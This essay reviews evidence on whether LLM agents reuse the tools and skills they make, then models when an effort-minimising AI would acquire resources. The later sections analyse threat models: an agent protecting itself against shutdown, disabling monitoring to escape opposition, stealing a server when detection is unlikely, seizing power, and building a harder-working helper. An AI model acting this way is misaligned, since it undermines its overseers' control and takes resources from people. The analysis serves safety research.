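A program such as clean_sales saves an agent work only if the agent uses it again and each use takes less work than starting from scratch. Papers on tool-making systems usually report whether the agent solves more tasks, not whether it does less work. That is weak evidence about the tools, because an agent can also solve more tasks by making more attempts.

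### How often agents reuse what they store

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that build libraries for mathematics. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that a program called Isabelle can check. One part of the system attempts the proofs, while another writes and improves lemmas, small results that might help with later proofs. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the published records of its successful proofs, the part attempting them received only 1,233. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, or six if we include lemmas that kept their name but changed in wording.

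TroVE, the other system, answers maths questions by writing Python programs. For each question, a model writes fifteen programs: five that don't use the library of stored functions, five that create a new function and five that use a stored one. The system then takes the most common answer. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 questions and found that it had stored only 15 functions of its own. It reused just two of them in correct answers, a total of three times. One tested whether a number was prime, and the other whether it was a perfect square.

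Both systems had beaten earlier methods, so something other than reuse must have helped. When the researchers stopped TroVE from using its library but still let it write fifteen programs, its accuracy rose on three of the four kinds of question they tested. They think most of its advantage came from making many attempts and taking a majority vote. A version of LEGO-Prover that could not share lemmas between problems solved only one problem fewer than the original, though this test covered twelve problems. LEGO-Prover's advantage probably came from retrying steps that had failed.

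Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that repeatedly asks a model for a proof. With the same number of attempts, GPT-4o solved 29.3% of a sample of problems using LEGO-Prover and 23.1% using the simpler method. But each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computation. When both methods were given the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler method 23.1%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and the simpler method 35.9%. The models sometimes copied a stored lemma into a proof, but never copied the same lemma into two proofs.

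By the break-even rule, most of the work that went into these libraries was wasted. Language models may still be able to reuse tools. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied to need new functions, since Python's standard packages already cover what the questions have in common. An agent that minimised effort over time would have noticed this and stopped writing functions.

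LAGO, which stores whole sub-agents and mostly fixes software bugs, reuses far more. In three versions with different coordinating models, Wu and colleagues found that 79 to 86% of the sub-agents used over a series of 50 tasks came from the library and the rest were new.

But a high retrieval count does not prove a benefit. LAGO retrieves a sub-agent when its description resembles the job. If a stored sub-agent for running tests contains only instructions that the model could easily write again, retrieving it a hundred times saves very little work. In a test on 50 difficult coding tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2, the coordinating model that used the library least, also solved the most problems. This is probably because it was the strongest model, but it suggests that reuse is a poor guide to performance.

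Removing the library is a more informative test. LAGO solved 30 of 50 tasks with its library and 24 without it. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the content of the reused sub-agents, it solved 28. Taken at face value, LAGO kept two-thirds of the library's benefit after the shuffling, so much of that benefit may come from having some ready-made instructions rather than from what the system had learned. But with only 50 tasks, each success rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and all these differences could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues accept that they have not isolated the effect of reuse, and they don't report whether it saved steps or tokens.

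### Skills written before trying the task

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills on 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. In one, the agent builds a pivot table from population and income data, and in another, it finds which river stations are at risk of flooding. A program checks each result. Every task comes with curated skills, which people wrote and reviewers checked. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

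For three of the combinations, the agents also wrote skills for themselves.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills added 18 to 25 percentage points. Self-written skills left the agents 8 to 12 points worse off than having none.

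The test of self-written skills used two separate sessions. In the first, an agent read the task, looked around the files and wrote one or more skills, with a guide from Anthropic on how to write them. It had instructions not to solve the task. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills to help and none of the first agent's reasoning.

Li and colleagues examined 12 Codex and Gemini runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of them, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content could not have affected the outcome. They also examined a Claude Code run in which the two sessions shared a workspace. The first agent had converted a three-dimensional scene correctly but saved the result only as a temporary file, because it was not supposed to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent had produced anything.

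Some skills also contained mistakes stated as fact. One gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agents that used it got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, which makes this example weaker evidence against the skill. The clearest success was also weak evidence of tool-making, because the skill listed the exact faults in the web page the second agent had to repair and was of little use for any other page.

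*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites an earlier version of SkillsBench for a milder result, that self-written skills brought no benefit on average. The change in procedure probably explains part of the difference. The old task format allowed only one continuous session, so an agent that wrote a skill still had everything it had just learned in its context when it began the task, and it lost little by ignoring the skill. In the two-session test, anything the first agent didn't write down was lost, as it would be for an agent returning to the same job a month later. The models and some of the tasks may also have changed.

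The new procedure is closer to real reuse, but the first agent has to write instructions for a job it has never finished, which few people could do well.

### Skills written after practice

Agents do better when they can learn from attempts at the task. Tao and colleagues tested Skill∞, which repeatedly revises a skill based on how an agent uses it. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna succeeded 45.5% of the time without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote just before attempting the task, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with skills from Skill∞.

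Skill∞'s advantage over human-written skills varied by field. In mathematics it reached 92%, compared with 40% for human-written skills, but there were only five tasks. Human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, where success may depend more on specialist knowledge that the agent cannot work out by trial and error.

While revising a skill, Skill∞'s optimising agent could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, which a working agent would often lack. The result shows that agents can write better skills than people do when they have good feedback. It is weaker evidence about agents without that feedback, such as an office agent that cleans a spreadsheet and never learns whether the total was right.

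Lin and colleagues tested MUSE-Autoskill on 75 SkillsBench tasks, running each task five times. It scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with skills it made itself and 59.7% with human-written ones. It made usable skills for only 47 of the tasks, and the researchers counted the other 28 as zero in the 53.4% score. On the 47 tasks, it scored 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written ones and 85.2% with its own.

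Without skills, the agent averaged 74.9% on the 47 tasks it could make skills for and 47.0% on all 75, so it must have scored practically nothing on the other 28. With human-written skills, the same arithmetic gives it about 24% on those 28. The human-written skills let the agent do some tasks it could not do before, while its own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do at least some of the time.

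The second kind of improvement is the one relevant to the argument from laziness, because clean_sales also repeats a job the agent has done before. But Lin and colleagues retested each skill on the task it came from. The next month's spreadsheet would be similar but not identical, and we can't tell from their main results how much of the gain would remain.

### Whether skills cost less than they save

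Lin and colleagues also measured how many tokens three agents, all running GPT-5.5, used to make a skill and to do a task with and without it. The figures are medians over the tasks for which each agent had made a skill, so we can put them into the break-even rule.

| Agent | Tokens to make a skill | Tokens per run without it | Tokens per run with it | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
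| Claude Code | 557,000 | 503,000 | 352,000 | 4 |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 364,000 | 579,000 | 499,000 | 5 |
| Codex | 446,000 | 325,000 | 922,000 | Never |

For a monthly spreadsheet, the first two agents would recover the tokens spent on the skill within half a year. Codex would use more tokens each month with the skill than without it.

The result for Codex reverses if we count time instead. Making a skill took it 229 seconds, and a run then took 423 seconds instead of 945, so the skill saved more time on its first use than it took to make. An agent would want to make such skills if it disliked waiting but would avoid them if it disliked using tokens. Whether a tool saves effort can therefore depend on what the agent, or whoever trained it, counts as effort.

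Skill∞ uses far more tokens. Optimising one skill took about 8.7 million input tokens, most of them text the model had already processed. Tao and colleagues do not report how many tokens the finished skills save. If each use saved 80,000, as with MUSE-Autoskill, a skill would need about 110 uses to save as many tokens as its optimisation used, not counting the work of improving the optimising agent's own instructions. This could be worthwhile for a company that does the same job every day, or for someone who cares mainly about getting the job right.

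When agents share a skill, only one of them has to do the work of making it. Lin and colleagues gave the skills from MUSE-Autoskill to a different agent, Hermes. Hermes's score rose from 37.2% to 51.9%, a larger gain than it got from human-written skills. Codex's skills did not help Hermes.

Shortening skills to save tokens raised the cost per task when Xu and Wu tried it on 40 SkillsBench tasks. They used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, for most of the runs. The original human-written skills averaged 4,550 tokens and the shortest versions 2,080. A task cost 0.62 cents with the original skill and between 0.66 and 0.75 cents with the shortened ones.

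The skill is only a small part of what the model reads. An agent calls the model many times during a task, and each call includes the whole conversation so far, including files and results. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and 95% of the input in these runs qualified for the lower price. Shortening the skill therefore removed some of the cheapest tokens. Xu and Wu also cite Xing and colleagues, who found that agents may explore more when a shorter skill leaves out details they need, and Dong and colleagues, who found that a skill can add to the cost by leading the agent to take unnecessary steps.

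Shortening the skills could also make them worse. The success rate fell from 42.5% to between 29% and 38% when a language model shortened them by rewriting, although with 40 tasks these drops could be due to chance. The rate stayed about the same when a program removed whole sentences and left the rest unchanged.

The small model used about 47,500 tokens per run with or without the original skill. Without it, only 26.7% of runs succeeded, so the model used about 178,000 tokens per success, compared with 112,000 with the skill. An agent that had to keep trying until it succeeded would therefore have good reason to read the skill, but one that wanted to do as little as possible would have no reason to, since a run uses about as many tokens either way.

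### Waiting to see whether a task recurs

A tool that takes five uses to save as much work as it took to make is a waste if the task never comes back. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models take this into account by giving them a stream of 60 numerical problems from eight families and letting them make at most three tools. In one family, for example, people standing in a circle leave one by one according to a counting rule, and the model has to work out who survives. A tool earned one point for the current problem and one for each later problem from the same family. Passing on a problem earned nothing.

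Three of the eight families were common and made up 85% of the problems on average, while the other five were rare. The model was told how many families there were, but not which were common. Wang and Xu generated 24 such streams and made sure that at least one of the first three problems in each came from a rare family.

Over 60 problems, a common family turns up about 17 times and a rare one about twice. Suppose the first three problems come from a common family, a rare one and another common one. A model that makes a tool for each has used up its allowance and can expect about 17 + 2 + 17, or 36 points. If it waits until a family appears a second time, it loses one point for each family it chooses, but it is much more likely to choose three common families, worth about 3 × 16, or 48 points. Sometimes a rare family repeats early and the model makes a tool for it. On average, waiting for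 a repeat earns 43.0 points on these streams, compared with 34.6 for making tools at first sight.

In the ski-rental problem, waiting to buy protects the skier from paying for skis that will hardly be used. Here, the reason to wait is that a tool takes up one of only three places, although it uses up no points.

Wang and Xu presented the same streams in four ways. In the most abstract version, the model drew coloured balls and decided whether to keep a colour. In the second, it saw the real problems and could claim a family without writing any code. In the third, it had to supply code with each claim. The code did not have to work, but the model was not told this. In the fourth, it wrote real scripts and ran them. The table shows what share of its choices each model made the first time it saw a colour or family.

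| Model | Coloured balls | Claim without code | Claim with code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models mostly waited when choosing balls but almost never waited when writing working scripts. For three of them, this changed as soon as they had to write code. The difficulty of the mathematics cannot explain the change, because they also waited when they could claim the same problems without writing code.

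The figures for GPT-5.4 mini rest on few choices. It wrote no script in 13 of the 24 streams, and claimed nothing in 17 of them when it could claim without code. Both GPT models also ran with reasoning switched off, because the interface did not allow reasoning together with tools. But their reasoning was also off in the ball game, and they still waited there.

The models' comments fit the pattern. Opus passed on an early ball because it was "still gathering information", but it began one stream of real problems by announcing a script for the first problem's type. In another stream, it justified its first script by saying that the type might recur. It had evidently thought of reuse, but did not wait to see whether the type came up again.

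Making a tool at first sight is not always a mistake. Wang and Xu calculate that if all mixtures of common and rare families were equally likely, waiting would earn 37.0 points and not waiting 36.7. Waiting had a large advantage because of how they built the streams, which the models could not have known in advance. The loss from being eager was also moderate. Haiku earned 37.5 points per stream with balls and 32.7 when it had to supply code, while perfect hindsight would have earned 49.7. The same model, with equivalent information, waited in one case and not in the other, and this difference needs explaining.

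### Putting a price on each tool

In a further test, Wang and Xu deducted up to 24 points from Haiku's score for every tool. With a 24-point deduction, almost no tool is worth making, because even a common family rarely comes up often enough to make up for the lost points. With balls, Haiku kept colours it hadn't seen before only 6% of the time, down from 23%, but when it had to write code, it still claimed new families nearly every time.

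Wang and Xu take this as a sign that Haiku responds to price in the abstract game but not when it writes code. But with three tools allowed, Haiku lost 33 points per stream with balls and 39 with code, when it could have avoided any loss by buying nothing. Since a single purchase can never lose more than 24 points, it must have bought more than one colour per stream on average. In the abstract game, it waited longer when the price was higher but still made bad purchases. This is only one small model, but it did not follow the break-even rule in either version.

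### Training a model to wait

Wang and Xu also tried to teach an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to wait. They used reinforcement learning on the ball game, rewarding the model for the points it collected. After training, the share of colours it kept at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. It waited just as well when the game used coins in a chest or arrows in a quiver instead of balls.

The training made no clear difference on the real problems. The share of first-sight choices went from 62% to 69% without code, from 76% to 67% with code and from 91% to 95% with working scripts. All of these changes could be due to chance. The model had apparently learned to play a kind of guessing game rather than a general habit of waiting before it invests. This was a single attempt with a fairly small model, so better training might well succeed.

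Wang and Xu suspect that the models' eagerness comes from how developers train them to write code. Training sets usually consist of unrelated problems with a separate reward for each, so training doesn't reward work that would only help with later problems. Wang and Xu did not test this explanation, but it seems plausible.

### A limit is not a dislike of effort

AllocBench tests whether a model invests sensibly, which is only part of what the argument from laziness depends on. The limit of three tools makes each one scarce, but it gives the model no reason to avoid the work of writing it. The main test deducted no more points for a 200-line script than for a 10-line one. A model that only minimised effort would have skipped all 60 problems and scored zero.

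The models mostly made tools too soon, which we would also not expect from short-sighted laziness about writing code, since that would lead a model to put off making them. They may have been short-sighted about points, since a script was often the only way to score on the current problem, but they readily gave up such points when the problems involved coloured balls.

A stricter test would subtract points for every token or step and vary how many similar tasks the model could expect.

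An agent system might still decide well when to make tools, even if the model that writes them does not. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide when a tool is worth making and another write the code. They haven't tried this, but most of the models already waited when they could claim a family without writing code. The foresight would then come partly from the people who designed the system.

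## When an effort-minimising AI would gather resources

The models in Wang and Xu's experiments usually made tools before they knew whether a task would recur. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when an AI agent that did minimise its effort over time would gather resources.

The agent has n tasks to do. It could acquire a resource, such as an extra server, that would save effort s on each task. Getting the server takes effort a. Other people may object, and r is the extra effort the agent expects their opposition to cause. If there is a 30% chance of an investigation that leaves it with 1,000 units of extra work, for example, r is 300. The agent acquires the server if

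n·s > a + r.

This is the break-even rule with opposition added. If s = 2, a = 500 and r = 300, the agent needs more than 400 tasks to justify the server.

If a more able agent could get the server with half the effort, the server would be worth getting for anything over 275 tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*: someone who becomes smarter and better resourced can change more of the world with the same effort. They ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would really turn down a friendly genie's offer to grant a large wish, such as an end to malaria. The genie reduces a and r to almost nothing, so even a very lazy person might make the wish.

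But greater ability also makes the tasks themselves easier, which leaves less effort to save. If it halves s as well as a, the threshold rises to 550 tasks, and if it halves r too, the threshold returns to 400. Greater ability therefore makes a lazy agent more inclined to gather resources only if it reduces the effort of getting them by a larger proportion than the effort of the work. This might happen to an agent that became much better at breaking into servers but no faster at cleaning spreadsheets.

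Gallow argues in *Instrumental Convergence?* that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want. People who assume, as some do, that a superintelligent agent would see little drawback to almost any action are therefore making a claim about its desires. This objection matters less here, because we have stipulated that the agent dislikes effort. But an agent that counted only its steps as effort might readily start an enormous computation if it could do so in one step.

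### Changing one assumption at a time

If nothing penalises the agent for leaving tasks undone, it has no reason to do them and no use for a server that makes them easier. But handling the requests may still take effort. Suppose reading and declining a request takes half a unit of effort and the agent expects 2,000 of them. It could save 1,000 units by stopping them from arriving, perhaps by disabling its inbox. Even an agent that does no work might therefore interfere with people to stop their requests.

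Now suppose the agent must do 1,000 tasks, each taking 5 units of effort. Each server takes 800 units to acquire, including the effort of dealing with expected opposition, and cuts the remaining effort by 40%.

| Server | Effort per task afterwards | Saving per task | Tasks needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 | 2.00 | 400 |
| Second | 1.80 | 1.20 | 667 |
| Third | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1,111 |
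| Fourth | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1,852 |
| Tenth | 0.03 | 0.02 | 39,700 |

The agent acquires two servers and stops. Its total effort is then 3,400 units, compared with 5,000 without servers. A third server would raise the total to 3,480. The agent also has to acquire the servers early, because each finished task leaves less work for a server to save. An agent that had already done 600 of the tasks would gain nothing from acquiring even one.

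With an endless stream of tasks and no discounting, the same agent would keep acquiring servers past the tenth, until upkeep made another one not worth having. If each server needed 0.05 units of maintenance per task, the agent would stop at eight. Discounting has a stronger effect. If the agent does one task a day, even the first server is worth acquiring only at a daily discount factor above about 0.9975.

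Some AI systems may face a nearly endless stream of requests. A customer-service agent, for example, keeps getting new customers, and new wants and competition may bring more requests as each becomes easier to answer. But an agent whose training scored one request at a time may give no weight to later ones.

A penalty for failure can give the agent a reason to acquire resources that save no work. Suppose that a failed task counts as much as 1,000 units of effort, and that a backup server reduces the chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%. The backup is then worth 5 units per task. If acquiring it takes 800 units of effort, it is justified after 160 tasks, compared with 400 for the server that saves labour.

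The penalty also changes the agent's incentives around being switched off. Without a penalty, being switched off would spare the agent work, so it might even misbehave to bring that about. But if its developers count every undone task as a failure, being switched off with 400 tasks left is as bad as 400,000 units of effort, which gives the agent a strong reason to protect itself. Developers could avoid this by not counting tasks that a shutdown interrupts, but they would then have to make sure the agent didn't try to provoke a shutdown.

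In an essay on whether AI will seek power, Crawford (2023) discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has succeeded. A dislike of effort would limit this checking. Suppose the AI treats an unnoticed fault as being as bad as 1,000 units of effort. If the first check lowers the chance of such a fault from 1% to 0.1%, it is worth 9 units, and if the second lowers it to 0.01%, it is worth 0.9. If each check took 5 units of effort, the AI would check once and stop.

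Strong opposition usually leads to restraint. If r is 3,000 instead of 300, the agent needs more than 1,750 tasks to justify the first server. But suppose the owner would let the agent use the server in return for work that takes 600 units of effort, and nobody would then object. The threshold would be 300 tasks, so the agent would rather do the work than take the server and risk an investigation. If people hardly ever noticed such thefts and r were only 50, taking the server would require 550 units instead of 600, and the agent would steal it because it is honest only when that takes less effort.

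### Henage's lazy AI

In *Laziness in AI* (September 2022), Richard Henage suggested penalising an AI for hard work, "especially hard work right now". Half of the AI's utility, the number it tries to maximise, would depend on not working above a certain threshold in the next hour. Another quarter would depend on the hour after that, then an eighth, and so on. After three easy hours, the AI would have permanently secured 87.5% of the utility it could ever get.

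Leave the threshold aside for a moment and suppose that all work counts against the AI. Each hour then matters half as much as the one before, which is the same as a discount factor of one half. A tool that saves s units every hour, starting next hour, is worth

s/2 + s/4 + s/8 + … = s.

The AI will therefore make a tool only if making it takes less effort than the tool saves in one hour. For example, it would write a program that saves 20 minutes of work an hour only if writing it took less than 20 minutes. The same comparison holds in every later hour, so the AI never becomes more willing to make tools.

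This rules out most large projects, but a computer can do many tasks in an hour. The server in the model takes 800 units to acquire and saves 2 per task, so Henage's AI would still acquire it if the AI did more than 400 tasks an hour. For a fast system, the penalty would need to shrink over seconds or minutes instead.

The threshold also does little to limit what a patient AI can build, because it limits only the pace of work. Suppose the AI may work up to 30 minutes an hour without penalty, and its ordinary tasks take ten. It can spend the other 20 minutes on a project, and so finish a 500-minute project in 25 hours. Because the weights add up to the AI's entire utility, they give it no reason to do its tasks, so Henage's scheme needs some further reward for useful work.

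Henage asked whether the penalty would cripple the AI, and for long projects it certainly would. Under the halving rule, a result that arrives in 24 hours is worth about one seventeen-millionth as much as the same result now. The AI might answer a quick question, but it would not read a large program before editing it or set up an experiment that takes a week. Garrett Baker objected in a comment that lazy AIs of this general kind could not do anything particularly complex or clever. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to avoid lazy AI because it would be less profitable.

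Such impatience would also make the AI harder to deter. Suppose it could save 30 minutes now by using a stolen password, but people would find out tomorrow and give it 10,000 minutes of extra work. At Henage's rate, tomorrow's punishment counts for less than a thousandth of a minute. But another commenter argued that an AI with a strong preference for the present could not plot for long, so if it turned against its developers, it would probably do so too early to succeed.

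A third commenter, Jon Garcia, suggested measuring laziness by the energy a plan needs or the computation it takes to find it. An AI that valued smiles might then speak kindly to people instead of wiring up their facial muscles, because the wiring would take far more energy. This is reassuring if the AI cares about one round of smiles. But an AI that added up the energy over fifty years might choose the wires, because they would stay in place while kind words have to be repeated.

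### How the power-seeking theorems treat effort

Some mathematical results support instrumental convergence, but they apply less directly to effort-minimising agents because they either leave out effort or average over goals unrelated to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. An agent acts in each region, may gain resources there that it can use elsewhere, and cares only about the final state of the regions. They call a plan a cheap lunch if it uses resources for a while but recovers them all, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. Suppose a region offers a cheap lunch, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. If the resources would let the agent achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes some resources from that region.

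In their example, each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and the agent can use one unit to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s to change, it burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

Burning a bit takes no effort in this example. Suppose instead that the agent has to produce just ten 1s and wants to do as little as possible. It burns ten bits and leaves the rest alone. We could also count the work an agent does in a region as part of that region's final state, so that the agent is no longer indifferent to the region. Under a further theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, this agent is still certain to take resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region. This condition is close to the rule n·s > a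 + r.

They use their model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that powerful AI would leave us alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. They reply that having sunlight available in the asteroid belt gives an AI no reason to spare the Earth, where each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Anyone claiming that an AI would leave the Earth alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. This is a good reply if the agent can always use more resources. An agent with a fixed number of tasks takes the easiest supply that is large enough, so Tipler could be right about that kind of agent.

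In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. For example, an agent might have the choice to be shut down now, or to stay on and choose later between two rooms. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the orders and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so staying on is better under most of these goals. Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind, and define power as an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals.

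In Turner and colleagues' framework, the effort of acquiring something matters less as the agent becomes more patient. An agent that cares only about the next moment has no general tendency to prefer the choice that leads to more options. One that maximises its average reward over an endless future ignores anything temporary, including the effort of reaching those options. A one-time effort of 800 units averages 0.0008 per task over a million tasks, and zero over an endless stream. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that the best plans for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an example in which reaching the more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

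Thorstad objects that an agent pursues the goals it has, not rearrangements of them. This seems especially relevant to a lazy agent. If nothing penalises it for unfinished tasks, we already know that shutdown earns it the highest reward, because shutdown involves no work. We therefore learn nothing about what it will do from the fact that most other rearrangements of its goals favour staying on.

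Thorstad also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. Most goals would then favour going to Dreamland, by the same method of counting states. If that is right, we have an easy way to make AI harmless. But if an agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being shut down, the number of states available is a poor guide to what it will choose.

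Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that many of these theorems concern agents without much moral understanding or motivation. We can include morality in the simple model as a further cost, m, for harming people:

n·s > a + r + m.

If m is 5,000, the threshold for the first server rises from 400 tasks to 2,900. Thorstad cites evidence that language models can reproduce many human moral judgements. That is encouraging, but a model that can predict people's objections may still give them little weight when it acts. A fixed m also gives no protection if the tasks are endless and the agent doesn't discount, because the savings eventually exceed it. The agent would have to count the harm again with every task, or refuse to cause it no matter how much effort that would save.

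### Whether seizing power is worth the trouble

Even if power would save an agent effort, seizing it may take more effort than it saves. Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, for example, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

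Crawford thinks extreme plans make sense only under extreme pressure to succeed. His example is an imaginary AI that wants to keep a button pressed and uses up one more star to make failure slightly less likely. This would be a terrible investment. Crawford expects people to build AI systems that weigh returns against costs, because those are worth paying for.

This is persuasive about stars and buttons, but the expense has to matter to the AI as well as to the people who fund it. An agent that minimises only its own effort may choose a plan that takes it five minutes and costs everyone else a fortune. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a related reply to people who expect AI to trade with us instead of robbing us. In their model, an agent that doesn't care about people trades only as long as trading is the easiest way to get what it wants, and trading may stop being the easiest way if the agent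 becomes much more powerful than we are.

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats power-seeking as a question of incentives. For an AI to seek power, it has to be able to plan, it has to care about the longer term, and seeking power has to be its best option. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the first two conditions by default. The third depends on how hard it would be for an AI to take over and how well people control it. These correspond to a and r in the simple model, and developers can raise both by securing their servers and watching what agents do.

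Tarsney thinks that the chance of nearly absolute power would tempt most agents, unless they could already expect a very good outcome without it or the downsides were very large. The lazy agent with 1,000 tasks and two servers still has 1,800 units of work ahead. Suppose that seizing complete control would free it from all of this, while a failed attempt would leave it with its old work and another 10,000 units. If the attempt took no effort, it would be worth making with a chance of failure below about 15%. If it took 1,500 units, the chance of failure would have to be below about 2.5%. If it took more than 1,800, the agent would do better to finish its work.

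Tarsney also remarks that in a world with many powerful actors, seeking power is dangerous and may rule out "a quiet, carefree, private life". A lazy agent wants something close to that life. A penalty for failure would make the agent less content. Tarsney points out that an agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect will mainly want power to protect itself from the few terrible ones, and failing a task could be one of those.

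Someone worried about AI could reply that it doesn't take many ambitious agents to cause a disaster. Tarsney writes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The effort involved evidently didn't deter the agents that sought unauthorised access in July 2026, but they weren't minimising effort.

### Useful resources and power over people

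Much of what a lazy agent would want takes nothing from anyone. If it stores a program or buys time on an idle server, it can do more, and people can still do as much as before. It gains power in the broad sense that it can bring about more outcomes, but not power over anyone in particular. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power starts to limit another's.

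If ten research teams share a hundred servers and an agent reserves fifty for itself, the teams' work can suffer even if the agent has nothing against them. Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking power in their sense tends to disempower others. In the simple model, that would depend largely on whether the resource is scarce and whether its owners can refuse.

People can also become obstacles. Suppose again that opposition adds 3,000 units of effort, so that the agent needs more than 1,750 tasks to justify the first server. If it could avoid that opposition by disabling the monitoring system for 1,000 units, the threshold would fall to 750. An agent with 1,000 tasks would then acquire the server, though the opposition would otherwise have deterred it. It still aims only to save effort on its tasks, but it now has a reason to reduce other people's ability to stop it. Monitoring is therefore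 a better deterrent if it is hard to disable.

An agent may also gain power over people without working for it. Suppose a company's staff give their agent the administrator's password to save themselves the effort of approving each of its requests. Even a very lazy agent would probably accept, since getting the password takes it no effort and nobody objects.

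## A lazy AI that builds a hard-working one

The agent in the simple model acquired servers to make its tasks easier, but it still did the tasks itself. It might save more effort by building a second agent to do them. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and pass all their work to it. The new mind need not share its maker's laziness, so whatever safety came from that laziness would be lost.

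The argument needs three premises:

1. Making the helper takes the agent less effort than doing the work.
2. Only the agent's own effort counts against it, however hard the helper works.
3. Nothing else the agent cares about rules the helper out.

For the earlier agent with 1,000 tasks, doing them unaided takes 5,000 units of effort, and doing them with two servers takes 3,400. If making a helper takes 600 units and checking its work takes one unit per task, the total is 1,600 units, so the agent makes the helper and does without the servers.

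Many agents can already start a helper agent with a single command, but making a more capable one may require training a new model. If laziness were a separate line in an agent's program, the agent could copy itself onto a rented server and delete that line from the copy. A language model has no such line because its habits are spread across billions of numbers. It might still start a copy of itself at a higher effort setting, if it has access to that setting.

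Yudkowsky and Soares write that a lazy AI would have "no compunctions" about building a hard-working one. This follows if the lazy AI cares only about completing its tasks and minimising its own effort. If it also cared about staying within its permissions, it might well have compunctions about building one.

Even if all three premises hold, a hard-working helper is not necessarily dangerous, because it could do the 1,000 tasks and stop. But someone has to tell it when to stop, and a lazy maker might write only "keep the inbox empty" and leave out the limits, unless it expected the omission to cause it more work later.

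### From satisficers to effort-minimisers

Armstrong had made a similar argument in 2011 about agents that rewrite themselves. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, he starts from the fact that an agent which always makes the best decision does at least as well on average as one that sometimes settles for less. If U is the thing the agent wants and E stands for the expected amount,

E(U with a maximiser) ≥ E(U with a satisficer).

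Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target. It could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan. Armstrong argues that this is the easier way if it is simple for the satisficer to rewrite itself.

A commenter added an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

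Sally has this problem only because she makes each decision separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would refuse the nine and could stay as she was. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that wanted more than eight paperclips but fewer than eleven would have good reason not to become a maximiser, because it would then make far too many.

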